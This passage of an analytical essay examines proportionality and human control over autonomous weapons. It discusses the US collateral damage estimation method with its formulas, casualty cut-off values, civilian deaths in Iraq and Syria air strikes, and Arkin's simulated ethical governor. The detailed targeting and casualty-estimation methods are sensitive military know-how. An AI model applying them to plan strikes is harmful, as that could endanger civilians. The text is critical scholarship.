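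Experts can disagree about a question that has a right answer, so the experiment does not prove that proportionality is underdetermined in these closer cases. But Statman and colleagues point out that no empirical test can establish whether a value judgement is true. An engineer who wanted to copy the experts who were right would therefore have no way to identify them.

### Consequences for tracking and tracing

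Kozlovski interprets the tracking condition as requiring a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them, and act on the result. If the reasons favour neither attacking nor holding back, the system has no result to act on. Kozlovski argues that existing proposals leave this problem unsolved. Tracking only normative reasons does not help, because good reasons often fail to settle a choice. Limiting in advance which reasons a system considers reduces the problem, but the remaining reasons may still conflict.

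Kozlovski also criticises the proximity scale because giving each reason a "proximity value" would require a unit that may not exist. He imagines software that helps an officer respond to a mutiny by unpaid soldiers. The officer could negotiate, punish the leaders or do something in between, and Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to calculate the best response from numerical weights. This criticism seems a little unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, whose scale orders reasons but does not measure their importance. It applies better to Suryana's numerical scores.

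A weaker form of tracking may still be possible. We could require a system never to do what the reasons clearly rule out, and to change its behaviour whenever the facts change enough to settle what it should do. The drone over the clinic fails even this test, because it dived at the truck after the air force had called off the raid. If the raid had gone ahead, reasonable officers might have disagreed about whether to attack the truck, and the weaker requirement would permit either choice.

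Tracing also becomes harder. Suppose software recommends the strike and explains that the radar threatens the aircrews. That is a reason to strike, but it does not explain why the threat should outweigh the harm to the patients. Kozlovski gives the example of a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy. If the user asks whether creaminess matters more than the pear's sweetness, the software can only repeat that the banana is creamy.

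Knowing that the recommendation did not rest on an obviously bad reason may be enough to judge whether an officer deserves blame for accepting it. An officer who has to justify the strike to others needs to know more, including any trade-off the designers built into the software. Kozlovski adds that people who see good reasons on both sides may be less inclined to challenge a recommendation, and so may approve a decision that does not express their own values.

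Kozlovski discusses two ways to decide such cases, but does not claim that either has yet been worked out for meaningful human control. The first is to choose a more precise meaning for a vague standard. For example, an army could define "excessive" more narrowly for a particular campaign. The second comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that people can create a new reason for an option by committing themselves to it. Neither approach satisfies the tracing condition if designers hide the choice in a software setting for which nobody accepts responsibility.

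### The reasonable commander

Lawyers can reply that the law relies on the judgement of a reasonable commander, not a single number, and that reasonable commanders may differ. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on NATO's bombing campaign suggested this standard in 2000. It expected commanders with different training and national histories to disagree in close cases, but to agree in many others that harm was clearly disproportionate. In its Galić judgment of 2003, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

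If this is right, the spread of answers in the experiment is less alarming, because one commander may lawfully order an attack that another may lawfully refuse. In another reply published with the 2019 report, the jurist Amichai Cohen goes further, arguing that "excessive" is deliberately vague and that the rule protects civilians mainly by obliging commanders to take care. They must gather the information a reasonable commander would gather, plan the attack to reduce harm, and warn civilians unless a warning would compromise the operation. Afterwards, the attacking force must investigate. According to Cohen, the few people whom international courts had convicted of breaching proportionality had also neglected precautions, and no court had convicted anyone for excessive harm alone.

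This reply shows that a machine need not find the one correct answer, but it leaves the engineer with a very wide range. Limits of 50 and 500 deaths for the headquarters both lie within the middle half of the academics' answers. Some answers in that range may still be unreasonable, since an answer is not reasonable just because a quarter of experts agree with it. Someone still has to choose a limit, with little guidance from the law.

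The standard also concerns how a person uses information. A commander who activates a weapon with a fixed limit on civilian deaths exercises this judgement when setting the limit, and the weapon only applies that limit. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, moves even further from numbers. It casts doubt on whether experts can offer practical guidance on proportionality and turns to virtue ethics, which begins with the character of the person who acts.

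### How well do people judge in combat?

Some defenders of autonomous weapons consider the search for a perfect answer irrelevant. Heller (2023) argues that a weapon should be judged by whether it complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers, who are bad at rational judgement in danger and uncertainty. A weapon also has no instinct for self-preservation, so it could wait longer before firing. Bo (2025), replying to Heller, disputes this way of comparing people with machines.

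In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) draws on experience to defend human judgement. In August 2009, Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, the machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

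Ramos accepts that software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake. But Ramos opposes letting machines make the decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks a computer only compares patterns, whereas people use context and social cues to interpret such a scene. Autonomous weapons may work, Ramos thinks, in simpler places such as the open ocean.

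The story shows how several sources can agree and still mislead a well-trained officer. It is also a clear example of tracing, since one person understood the decision and immediately accepted responsibility. It does not show how often people make such mistakes or whether a machine would make fewer. By itself, it is at least as good an argument against relying on human judgement as for it. This type of error is not rare. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification.

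The platoon's mistake in Khowst was also about who was at a location, not about proportionality, and investigators could establish it afterwards. We can therefore compare how often people and machines misidentify targets, but we can't make the same comparison for most proportionality judgements because there is no agreed answer to count errors against.

### Training and testing without correct answers

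Engineers usually train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, then test it on new examples with known labels. They call the correct labels the "ground truth". For a tank detector, each label records whether the picture shows a tank. For proportionality, the label would have to record whether the expected harm was excessive, and different experts would label the same attack differently.

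Averaging their answers hides the disagreement without resolving it. Suppose an engineer trained a model on the academics' limits for the headquarters. Penalising squared errors would pull the model towards the mean, about 2,000 deaths, while penalising absolute errors would pull it towards the median, 125. For the officers' answers, the figures would be about 11,400 and 50. The choice of error penalty, which most commanders have never heard of, could therefore change the limit more than two-hundredfold. The engineer could discard the most extreme answers, but would then be deciding whose views on civilian deaths count.

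Records of real attacks would not solve the problem either, because they show what commanders approved, which may not be what they should have approved. There are too few court judgments to learn from. Casualty counts can improve estimates of harm but do not establish whether the harm was justified.

Engineers can still collect cases at both extremes, where experts broadly agree, and check that the machine rejects attacks with plainly excessive harm and does not reject those with very little. They can also check that its answers to related cases are consistent. If everything else stays the same, more expected deaths should never make an attack more acceptable, and a more valuable target should never lower the limit on acceptable harm. The order in which cases are presented should not change the answers.

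A machine can pass all the comparison tests and still allow far too many deaths. One that always allowed ten thousand deaths for an attack on a headquarters and five thousand for an attack on an airbase would be consistent, respond to military value and ignore irrelevant details. The extreme cases would probably reveal the problem, but they could not show whether the limit should be 50 deaths or 500.

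Designers could have the machine refer cases between the extremes to a person. Kozlovski mentions a similar proposal for AI systems to make no recommendation when reasons do not settle a choice, and warns that such systems might be of little use if these cases are common. They are probably common in war, since Statman and colleagues think the expected harm in most attacks lies between the extremes. Testers could at least check that the machine identifies doubtful cases and passes them on in time, with the facts a reasonable commander would want. For a drone without a radio link, designers would have to decide beforehand whether it should attack in such cases.

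## A planned air strike and its collateral damage estimate

Commanders have to approve or reject air strikes even when experts would disagree about whether the expected harm is excessive. Armed forces divide this judgement among many people, most of whom finish their part before the aircraft takes off. If the whole-system reply is right that people can supply the understanding a weapon lacks, a carefully planned strike should be one of the clearest examples.

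### A pilot above the clouds

Merel Ekelhof, who talked to more than 50 practitioners for her research on military targeting, described such a strike in *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 ICRC blog post. Umbrello's *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (2021) retells the example from Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

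An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud. The bombs steer themselves by GPS to a set of coordinates. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the collateral damage, a recommended choice of weapons, the points to aim at and a weather forecast. According to the estimate, the risk to civilians is low as long as the crew takes certain precautions. The pilot then works through a standard targeting cycle of six steps:

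1. **Find.** The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the target. The coordinates are already in the navigation system.
2. **Fix.** Sensors would normally confirm that this is the right target. The pilot cannot see the compound through the cloud, and so relies on the aircraft's systems and on the approval that headquarters gave earlier.
3. **Track.** The crew keeps its information about the target up to date. A compound does not move, so there is little to do.
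4. **Target.** Somebody checks the law, the rules of engagement, the likely collateral damage and the risk to friendly forces. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander did this before the flight, and the pilot only has to load the data.
5. **Engage.** A computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot presses the switch, and the bomb guides itself to the coordinates.
6. **Assess.** The crew reports what it can about the result. In this weather that is not much, and other people may have to find out what the bomb did.

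The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or works out whether the attack is lawful. Because the estimated risk is low, the crew may not need to ask for approval again in flight.

People disagree about whether such a pilot has meaningful control. Article 36 has argued that someone who presses a button in response to a computer's indication, without understanding the situation, lacks meaningful control. An article in Just Security is more generous about a similar case, in which a fighter pilot fires at an enemy aircraft too far away to see.

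In the ICRC post, Ekelhof argues that this is probably the wrong question. The people who chose the target, estimated the harm and judged proportionality made the critical decisions, and the pilot was only one part of a larger system. She calls this "distributed control" and suggests asking whether the military organisation as a whole controls its targeting. On this view, the pilot's ignorance need not matter, as long as someone else knows about the civilians and can act in time.

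### How analysts estimate the harm

Specially trained analysts produce the collateral damage estimate in the pilot's briefing. The United States officially released its method in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The military has since revised the method. In August 2026, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) issued a syllabus for a five-day course that qualifies analysts, based on a July 2024 version of the method.

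In the 2015 version, analysts and commanders answer five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many casualties will there be? Is the harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

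To answer the second and third questions, analysts draw a danger area around the target. Its radius depends on how far the weapon's effects reach and how far from the target it may land. The second quantity combines two errors, the weapon's inaccuracy and the uncertainty about where the target is:

*total error* = √(*delivery error*² + *location error*²)

If 90% of bombs land within three metres of the aim point, and the target is 90% likely to be within four metres of its recorded position, the total error is five metres.

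If the danger area contains no civilians or civilian buildings, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analysts move up a level and try to shrink the area by restricting how the crew may attack.

| Level | What the analysts consider | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The largest danger area of almost any conventional US weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
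| 2 | Precision-guided weapons in general | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuse | That warhead, or one with a smaller danger area |
| 4 | How well nearby buildings withstand blast | Usually a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target |
| 5 | The expected number of civilian casualties | An attack under set conditions, perhaps only by day or by night |

In the first three levels, the danger area ends where a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Level 4 assumes civilians are indoors, so it uses damage to buildings as a proxy for injuries to people. Each level adds restrictions, which can make the mission more likely to fail or put the crew in more danger.

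At level 5 the analysts calculate a number of casualties for each building in the danger area:

*C* = (*A* / 1000) × *D* × *f*

Here *A* is the affected floor area in square feet and *D* is the usual number of people per 1,000 square feet. Analysts look up *D* in a table that gives separate figures for day, night and special events for each type of building, such as schools, hospitals and village houses. For a guided bomb that explodes underground or inside its target, the casualty factor *f* is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the danger radius, and 0.25 if the building reaches only into the outer half.

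Suppose a two-storey school near the compound has 12,000 square feet of floor space, of which a quarter, or 3,000 square feet, lies in the outer half. If the table lists 20 people per 1,000 square feet by day and none at night, the estimate is 3 × 20 × 0.25 = 15 casualties by day and zero at night. With a limit of ten, the analysts would mark the target "night attack only".

The calculation depends on the building's size and use and the time of day, but not on who is actually inside. The estimate would omit anyone sheltering in the school overnight unless somebody told the analysts. The method lets them replace the table's figures with better information, such as from watching who comes and goes, but the refined estimate is valid only while the observation continues.

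The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge these limits, describing the estimates as "perishable" and warning commanders not to treat them as exact. The method leaves out passers-by nobody could have predicted, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off stored ammunition. If the pictures of the area are more than 90 days old, the analyst has to tell the commander about the additional risk. An earlier version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), allowed pictures up to 180 days old if there was no sign that the area had changed, although families can move in or out much faster than that.

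The method also covers only one side of proportionality. It contains no formula for military advantage, and it leaves the fifth question, whether the harm is excessive, to the commander. This seems sensible because experts disagree widely about how the harm compares with the military advantage.

### The casualty cut-off value

For years American forces used a limit on estimated civilian casualties, called the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", to decide who had to make the comparison. Under the 2015 method, if the estimate exceeded the limit at every time of day, only the secretary of defense or the president could approve the attack, unless they had delegated that authority.

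Defense Daily, a trade publication, traced the idea's history through Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer who helped run the air war against Islamic State (ISIS). On the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, Gersten's team found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because four unidentified people were standing near him. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, partly so commanders would not have to argue with lawyers during an operation.

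The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the administration relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. It also varied with the target. Gersten put it at 30 for Osama bin Laden and said it was typically zero for a low-level commander. In effect, officials assigned a number of civilian lives to each class of target without a unit of military value to calculate it from.

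The cut-off value mainly served to send hard cases to someone more senior, much as designers might have a machine refer doubtful cases to a person. It differs from the legal limit, though the two are easily confused. An attack above the value could be lawful, and one below it could still be disproportionate, for example if it killed twenty people to destroy one lorry.

Referral helps only if the senior person examines the case. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to accept up to 15 casualties. "100 times out of 100", Gersten said, Austin told him to do what he thought best. This is one officer's recollection, and Austin may have had good reason to trust him. But if it was typical, the procedure left the decision with the officer who had referred it.

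The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had been neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch replied that it had at least forced commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths were acceptable. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to less civilian harm. David Deptula, a retired general, objected that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law required and prolonged the war, which gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities.

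Woods and Deptula could both be right, since a limit can protect civilians in each strike and still lengthen the war. Without a numerical limit, more depends on the individual commander's judgement, and we have seen how widely officers' judgements can differ.

### Does good planning make full autonomy unproblematic?

Umbrello combines Ekelhof's account of military organisation with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of design. At the operational level, planners choose the target, the weapon and the harm they will accept. At the design level, engineers build the weapon to meet the tracking and tracing conditions. Umbrello thinks the two levels depend on each other, because planners cannot control a weapon that behaves unpredictably and engineers need to know what the planners require of it.

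An autonomous weapon controlled at both levels would act only within a plan that people had made. Umbrello concludes that "full" autonomy is then unproblematic and might even increase meaningful human control, as better automation can in a car. Umbrello argues that a ban should target particular types of weapon rather than autonomy itself, but does not call for anyone to develop fully autonomous weapons.

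The argument has some force in Ekelhof's example. If an autonomous aircraft replaced the F-16 and its pilot, it would fly to the same place and release the same bomb at the same moment. The pilot was not checking for civilians, so the change would not remove a check.

Suppose, however, that a family fleeing the fighting moves into an outbuilding of the compound an hour after the briefing. Cloud hides them from the sensors. The coordinates are still correct, and tracking a building requires little more than knowing where it is, so the pilot finds the target as before. The lawyers have already approved the attack. The computer indicates the usual moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch. Afterwards the crew may not learn that anyone was there.

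The strike therefore fails the tracking condition, because the bomb falls whether or not there is a family in the outbuilding. The organisation could correct this, but somebody would have to keep watching the compound after the briefing, perhaps with a drone below the clouds or through an informant, and recognise that the family's arrival undermined the estimate. They would also have to reach the pilot before the bomb's release, because after that it follows its coordinates whatever anyone learns. None of the six steps guarantees that this will happen.

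An autonomous aircraft would do no worse here, but only because the crewed aircraft does so badly. In clear weather, it could do worse. The New York Times investigation of American air strikes, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, describes how a pilot could call off an attack on seeing a civilian walk into the target area. An autonomous replacement would remove this check unless its designers gave it an equally good one.

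Umbrello accepts that planning may not be enough when a situation changes during an attack, but associates this problem mainly with weapons on the ground and with targets that nobody selected in advance. The example of the family shows that it can also arise in an air strike on a fixed target, because people can enter or leave the compound after the strike is planned.

Umbrello treats civilian deaths caused by an autonomous weapon as a consequence of the plan if they fall within the harm that planners lawfully accepted. If the weapon causes disproportionate harm beyond that, Umbrello treats this as a technical failure and asks whether its designers and users made the weapon as responsive as possible. The family's deaths fit neither description well. Nobody accepted them in advance, but the aircraft, the bomb and the software all worked as intended. The failure was that nobody had the job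 of checking whether the estimate was still true in the hours before the strike.

The strike comes somewhat closer to meeting the tracing condition, because an identifiable commander approved it and could know that estimates go out of date. Whether that commander is to blame depends on what the planners could have foreseen. If families in the area often took shelter in outbuildings, someone should have looked again before the attack.

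### What happened in Iraq and Syria

In real strikes, civilians often enter the target area too late to be included in the collateral damage estimate. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation, analysed 1,311 confidential military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that the strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. In more than half of these cases, one or two civilians died because they entered the target area after the aircraft had fired. Officials often called such deaths unavoidable, but Khan found that a wider camera view or additional drones might have prevented many of them.

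In other cases civilians had been there all along. Aerial video often does not show people inside buildings, under trees or beneath the tarpaulins that shade market stalls. Because analysts used visible movement as a proxy for people, they sometimes reported no civilian presence when families were sleeping through the day during Ramadan or sheltering indoors from the summer heat.

Continuous observation doesn't always solve this problem. In January 2017 a drone crew watched a building in East Mosul and exchanged messages about the men they saw there. After concluding that ISIS was using it, they attacked. The building was an abandoned school that ISIS had ordered three families to move into. The strike killed eight civilians.

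The careful planning that Ekelhof describes is also the exception. According to the text on the Pulitzer Prizes page, analysts working on a planned strike often had weeks or months of video, and generally made a full computer estimate of the casualties. But an overwhelming majority of strikes in the campaign were "dynamic", meaning that forces identified and attacked the target within minutes or hours. If the strike was urgent, they were more likely to improvise a judgement from a video feed. The 2015 method allows quick estimates in the field as a "degraded mode". Khan found that strikes planned well in advance also frequently killed civilians.

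We cannot tell from these figures how often estimates are wrong. The records cover only strikes that someone had reported for harming civilians, and the Times had received fewer than half of the assessments. An earlier sample gives a better idea of how common civilian deaths were. GIJN's *How the NYT’s Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War* recounts that Khan and a sociologist investigated 103 strikes in one part of northern Iraq. One in five had killed a civilian, which was 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. But this compares two counts made after the strikes. To test the estimates, we would need to compare the casualties analysts predicted for each strike with those that occurred.

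The Pentagon does not seem to have systematically compared predicted deaths with actual ones. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that he had not seen it do so in more than 20 years of work on the subject. A Pentagon spokesman said that it was generally impractical to isolate the effect of one estimation tool, because so many other things influence civilian casualties, including the enemy's actions. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He said such statistics were practical and necessary, since there were observable differences between predicted and actual harm.

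Lewis seems right that the military could at least try. But it would need reliable counts of the dead, and in the records Khan examined, investigators had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. The inputs could also be poor. Garlasco recalled using old census figures to plan strikes on Iraq in 2003, and had since worked with a university on using mobile-phone data to estimate when people were in an area. Better estimates would not always mean fewer strikes, because where the old figures were too high, commanders could use more force than they had thought.

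An accurate estimate of the people nearby is of little use if the target is misidentified. According to both the 2009 and 2015 versions of the method, misidentified targets cause most incidents of collateral damage. In July 2016 American forces bombed what they took to be three ISIS staging areas near the Syrian village of Tokhar, and reported that they had killed 85 fighters. Khan writes that they had hit houses where villagers were sheltering for the night, and killed more than 120 of them.

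A strike in West Mosul on 17 March 2017 combined several of these problems. American forces dropped a guided bomb with a delayed fuse on a building where two snipers were firing from the second floor. The bomb killed the snipers but also set off explosives that ISIS had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the estimation method does not count secondary explosions. According to Defense Daily, the investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved the strike if he had known how many people were inside.

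## Arkin's ethical governor and later attempts to compute proportionality

Planners usually finish estimating civilian harm before the aircraft takes off, and the bomb may fall without anyone looking at the target again. A weapon could instead carry software that checks each attack just before it happens. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin designed such a check with funding from the US Army Research Office. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that ran in simulation. Its name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits.

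### Permission to fire

The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. Its rules include prohibitions, which forbid some attacks, such as those on hospitals or outside the mission area, and obligations, which require others, such as those on enemy convoys. Each rule combines a logical formula that the computer evaluates with an explanation that people can read. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in the robot's long-term memory, and changing one requires two-key authorisation. Staff write new rules of engagement for each mission.

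Before the robot may fire, the proposed attack has to pass five checks:

1. Someone has authorised the robot to use lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need for the attack.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Staff set the threshold before the mission.
3. No active prohibition applies.
4. At least one active obligation applies.
5. The software can find a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target without too much collateral damage.

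If a check fails, the robot holds its fire and continues its mission. When a rule blocks an attack, the governor also reports that rule to the planning software or the human commander. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies the person as a noncombatant and calls on friendly forces to take them prisoner.

The third check works much like the first of the two rules for self-driving cars, since in both a law can block a more proximal reason to act. The fourth lets the robot attack only what somebody has told it to attack, so the robot is more restrained than a soldier, who may usually attack any lawful target.

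The governor gathers evidence again each time the other software proposes an attack. In this respect it tracks the situation better than the F-16 pilot above the clouds, who relied on an estimate made before the flight. If an ambulance drove up to the target and the sensors recognised it, the next evaluation could give a different result.

Arkin also addressed the tracing condition, though not by that name. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan present a prototype "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission and discuss the possible consequences of letting operators override the governor. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for review after the action, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from attacking illegally.

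### The search for a less harmful strike

The fifth check is the governor's version of proportionality. The software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and considers every position from which the robot could release it successfully. It discards positions from which an attack would break a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates the "carnage", which includes damaged buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops, and it keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is acceptable for this target, the robot may attack. Otherwise the software repeats the search with the next most effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not attack.

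In simplified form, this is a problem of constrained optimisation. Among the possible attacks *a*, the software looks for the one that

maximises *p*(*a*) subject to *h*(*a*) ≤ *L*

where *p* is the probability of success, *h* is the expected number of civilian deaths and *L* is the limit.

In the prototype, the limit depends on the target's "military necessity", a priority from 1 to 5:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
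|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin and colleagues describe these values as purely hypothetical. For a target of necessity 5 there is effectively no limit, because "high" is the top category. In the weapon data, which are also invented, a Hellfire missile is 20% effective against a small convoy and endangers civilians within 20 feet, while a 500-pound bomb is 90% effective and endangers them within 2,000 feet. The software evaluates the most effective weapon first, so it would evaluate the bomb before the missile.

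### Two simulated missions

Arkin and colleagues describe two tests in detail. In both, a simulated drone flies over an area with two zones where it is allowed to attack, and its other software proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies.

In the first scenario, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral in a cemetery. The software treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack under a rule that protects cultural property. The rule's text forbids attacks on such property, but its formula forbids attacks on anything near it, using nearness as a proxy for harm. The governor does not take into account how many mourners might die or what killing the soldiers would achieve.

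In the second test, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition forbids attacking the convoy, and an obligation requires the drone to attack it. The software rejects release positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments. It then finds one from which the bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and the governor permits the attack.

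Arkin and colleagues call the military necessity in this mission "relatively low" in one passage and moderate in another. This may be a slip, but in their table, whether the drone is allowed to cause medium collateral damage depends on whether military necessity is rated 2 or 3.

The tests show that the software can apply its rules to a set of facts and search for a better release position, but not that a real drone could obtain those facts. The simulation supplied the identity of the soldiers and the location of the hospital, and the designers chose the weapon data and the necessity level. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume robots will be able to identify targets accurately in the confusion of war. They did not compare the governor's decisions with those of officers.

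The rule about hospitals would have saved the patients in the village if the drone's map showed the clinic and the blast would have reached it. But it would also have blocked the attack at five o'clock, when the building was empty and the commander thought the damage justified. A flat prohibition means the machine doesn't have to judge proportionality, but it also forbids some lawful attacks.

### A worked example

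Suppose the limit is two expected civilian deaths and the drone has three ways to attack:

| Option | Probability of success | Expected deaths | Expected deaths with four times as many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 6 | 24 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The governor rejects A because it exceeds the limit, and selects B. C would cause fewer deaths, but the software considers a less effective option only when it has rejected the more effective one.

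Suppose the buildings hold four times as many people as estimated. B would then cause 4.8 expected deaths, and only C would pass. But unless someone corrects the estimate, the governor still selects B, and the attack satisfies every rule in the software.

Even a suspicion that the estimate is wrong can change the result. If there is a probability *q* that four times as many people are present, the expected deaths from B are

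1.2(1 − *q*) + 4.8*q* = 1.2 + 3.6*q*

which exceeds 2 once *q* is above about 0.22. An engineer who enters only the most likely number of people will therefore get B, while one who allows for a 25% chance of the larger number will get C. Arkin's design sets a minimum certainty for identifying the target, but the published search has no such threshold for the number of bystanders.

### Why a fixed limit is not proportionality

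A limit of two deaths applies equally to a lorry and a headquarters, but the law compares the harm with the advantage. Let *N* be the largest number of civilian deaths that would be justified if the attack were certain to destroy the target. In a simple model, an attack that succeeds with probability *p* justifies up to *pN* expected deaths. By this standard, A is proportionate only if *N* is at least 6.7, B only if *N* is at least 1.5, and C only if *N* is at least 0.2.

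Only C is acceptable for a minor target with *N* = 1, while all three options are acceptable for an important target with *N* = 10. If the air force calls off the raid that the attack was meant to protect, *N* may fall almost to zero, and the drone should not attack. A governor with a fixed limit of two picks B in all three cases.

Arkin's table improves on this because the limit rises with military necessity, but people have to supply the necessity level. The governor can recalculate the harm whenever its sensors detect a change, while the necessity level stays the same until somebody updates it. The design includes a link to outside intelligence, so headquarters could perhaps send a new level, as long as the link works.

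A strike can also be proportionate and still cause more harm than it should, because the law separately requires attackers to minimise civilian harm. With *N* = 10, choosing A over B raises the probability of success by 0.1 and adds 4.8 expected deaths. Someone has to decide whether the higher chance of success justifies those deaths. The governor always selects the more effective weapon if it stays within the limit, so the programmers already made that moral choice when they set the order in which the software tries the weapons.

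### The hard judgement is in the inputs

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, distinguished an "easy" proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to reduce the harm from an attack by choosing a suitable weapon and aiming it well. The US military already had software for this. If 200 children were in a school near the target, the software might find a bomb that killed 50 instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all if 50 children would die. In the worked example, the governor solves the easy problem when it picks B, but whoever set the limit at two had to solve the hard one.

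Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics who wanted a ban on autonomous targeting, also called the governor a "back-end system" that depends on information from other systems nobody had yet built. The governor could not itself tell a baby from a wounded soldier. Arkin and colleagues had stated this dependence as an assumption, so the two sides disagreed mainly about whether the assumption was reasonable. Sharkey goes too far in claiming that the governor had no inference engine, since the prototype contained a program that drew conclusions from logical rules, though it could only combine facts that somebody else had provided.

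The dispute was partly about language. Sharkey borrowed the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had warned that programmers mislead themselves when they name code after what they hope it will do. The governor's search for a weapon is a good example. Its designers named it "Calculate_Proportionality", but most of it minimises damage, and only one line compares that damage with military advantage, using a table of invented values.

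Sharkey argues that machines that follow ethical rules are not themselves ethical. In Sharkey's example, a care-home owner saves money by letting the residents freeze, until a court makes the owner install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, since the people who required it made the moral decision. This is a fair objection to some of Arkin's language, but it is weaker against the governor itself, because a thermostat, like the car that stops at a red light, can respond to human reasons without understanding them. However, acceptable civilian harm varies with the target and the state of the war, while a safe room temperature stays the same.

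Peter Asaro made a related case for a ban in 2012. According to Devitt's summary in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), he argued that autonomous weapons cannot track the reasoning that the law requires and do not adapt when morally relevant features of their surroundings change. The governor adapts to some of these changes, but only those its designers turned into evidence for a rule. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that proportionality is hard to turn into constraints because it is hard to assess.

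### Arkin's answer

Arkin replies that robots should be judged against human soldiers. Tufts University course slides quote him as saying that he does not expect an unmanned system to be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield", but he thinks robots can behave more ethically than human soldiers are capable of doing. If he is right, an army that refused to use robots because they made mistakes could cause more civilian deaths.

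This answer works best where people can count mistakes, such as misidentified targets. Investigators could also compare how many civilians die when officers choose the weapon and aim point with how many die when software chooses them for the same targets. The experts disagree about the hard problem, so there are no agreed answers to count mistakes against.

A machine may apply a limit with less bias than a person. Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, points out that a pilot who badly wants a strike to go ahead may adjust the estimate, perhaps unconsciously, until it falls below the limit. Software would not adjust the estimate for that reason. But commanders also tend to overrate the advantage of their own plans, and if they set the limit, the software will apply their bias.

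Arkin told Hyman that he had no idea whether the Pentagon would use the governor. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback", he said. In an interview with Robohub, he described a later version for health care.

### Choosing an aim point faster than a person can

The easy problem still matters a great deal to people near the target. Devitt imagines a child walking into a building after the weapon's launch. The weapon might abort, change its payload or steer elsewhere. If it could compare the harm from hitting different corners of the building faster than a person could, it might save the child and still destroy the target. Devitt suggests that this would be justified if the machine's reasoning were robust, but leaves open whether the weapon would still be under meaningful human control.

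Such a comparison avoids much of the difficulty with proportionality. If both corners are equally good for destroying the target, the military advantage is the same, so the weapon should strike at the corner with fewer expected deaths, and nobody needs to convert advantage into lives. That conversion is necessary only if the safer corner makes success less likely, as with options B and C.

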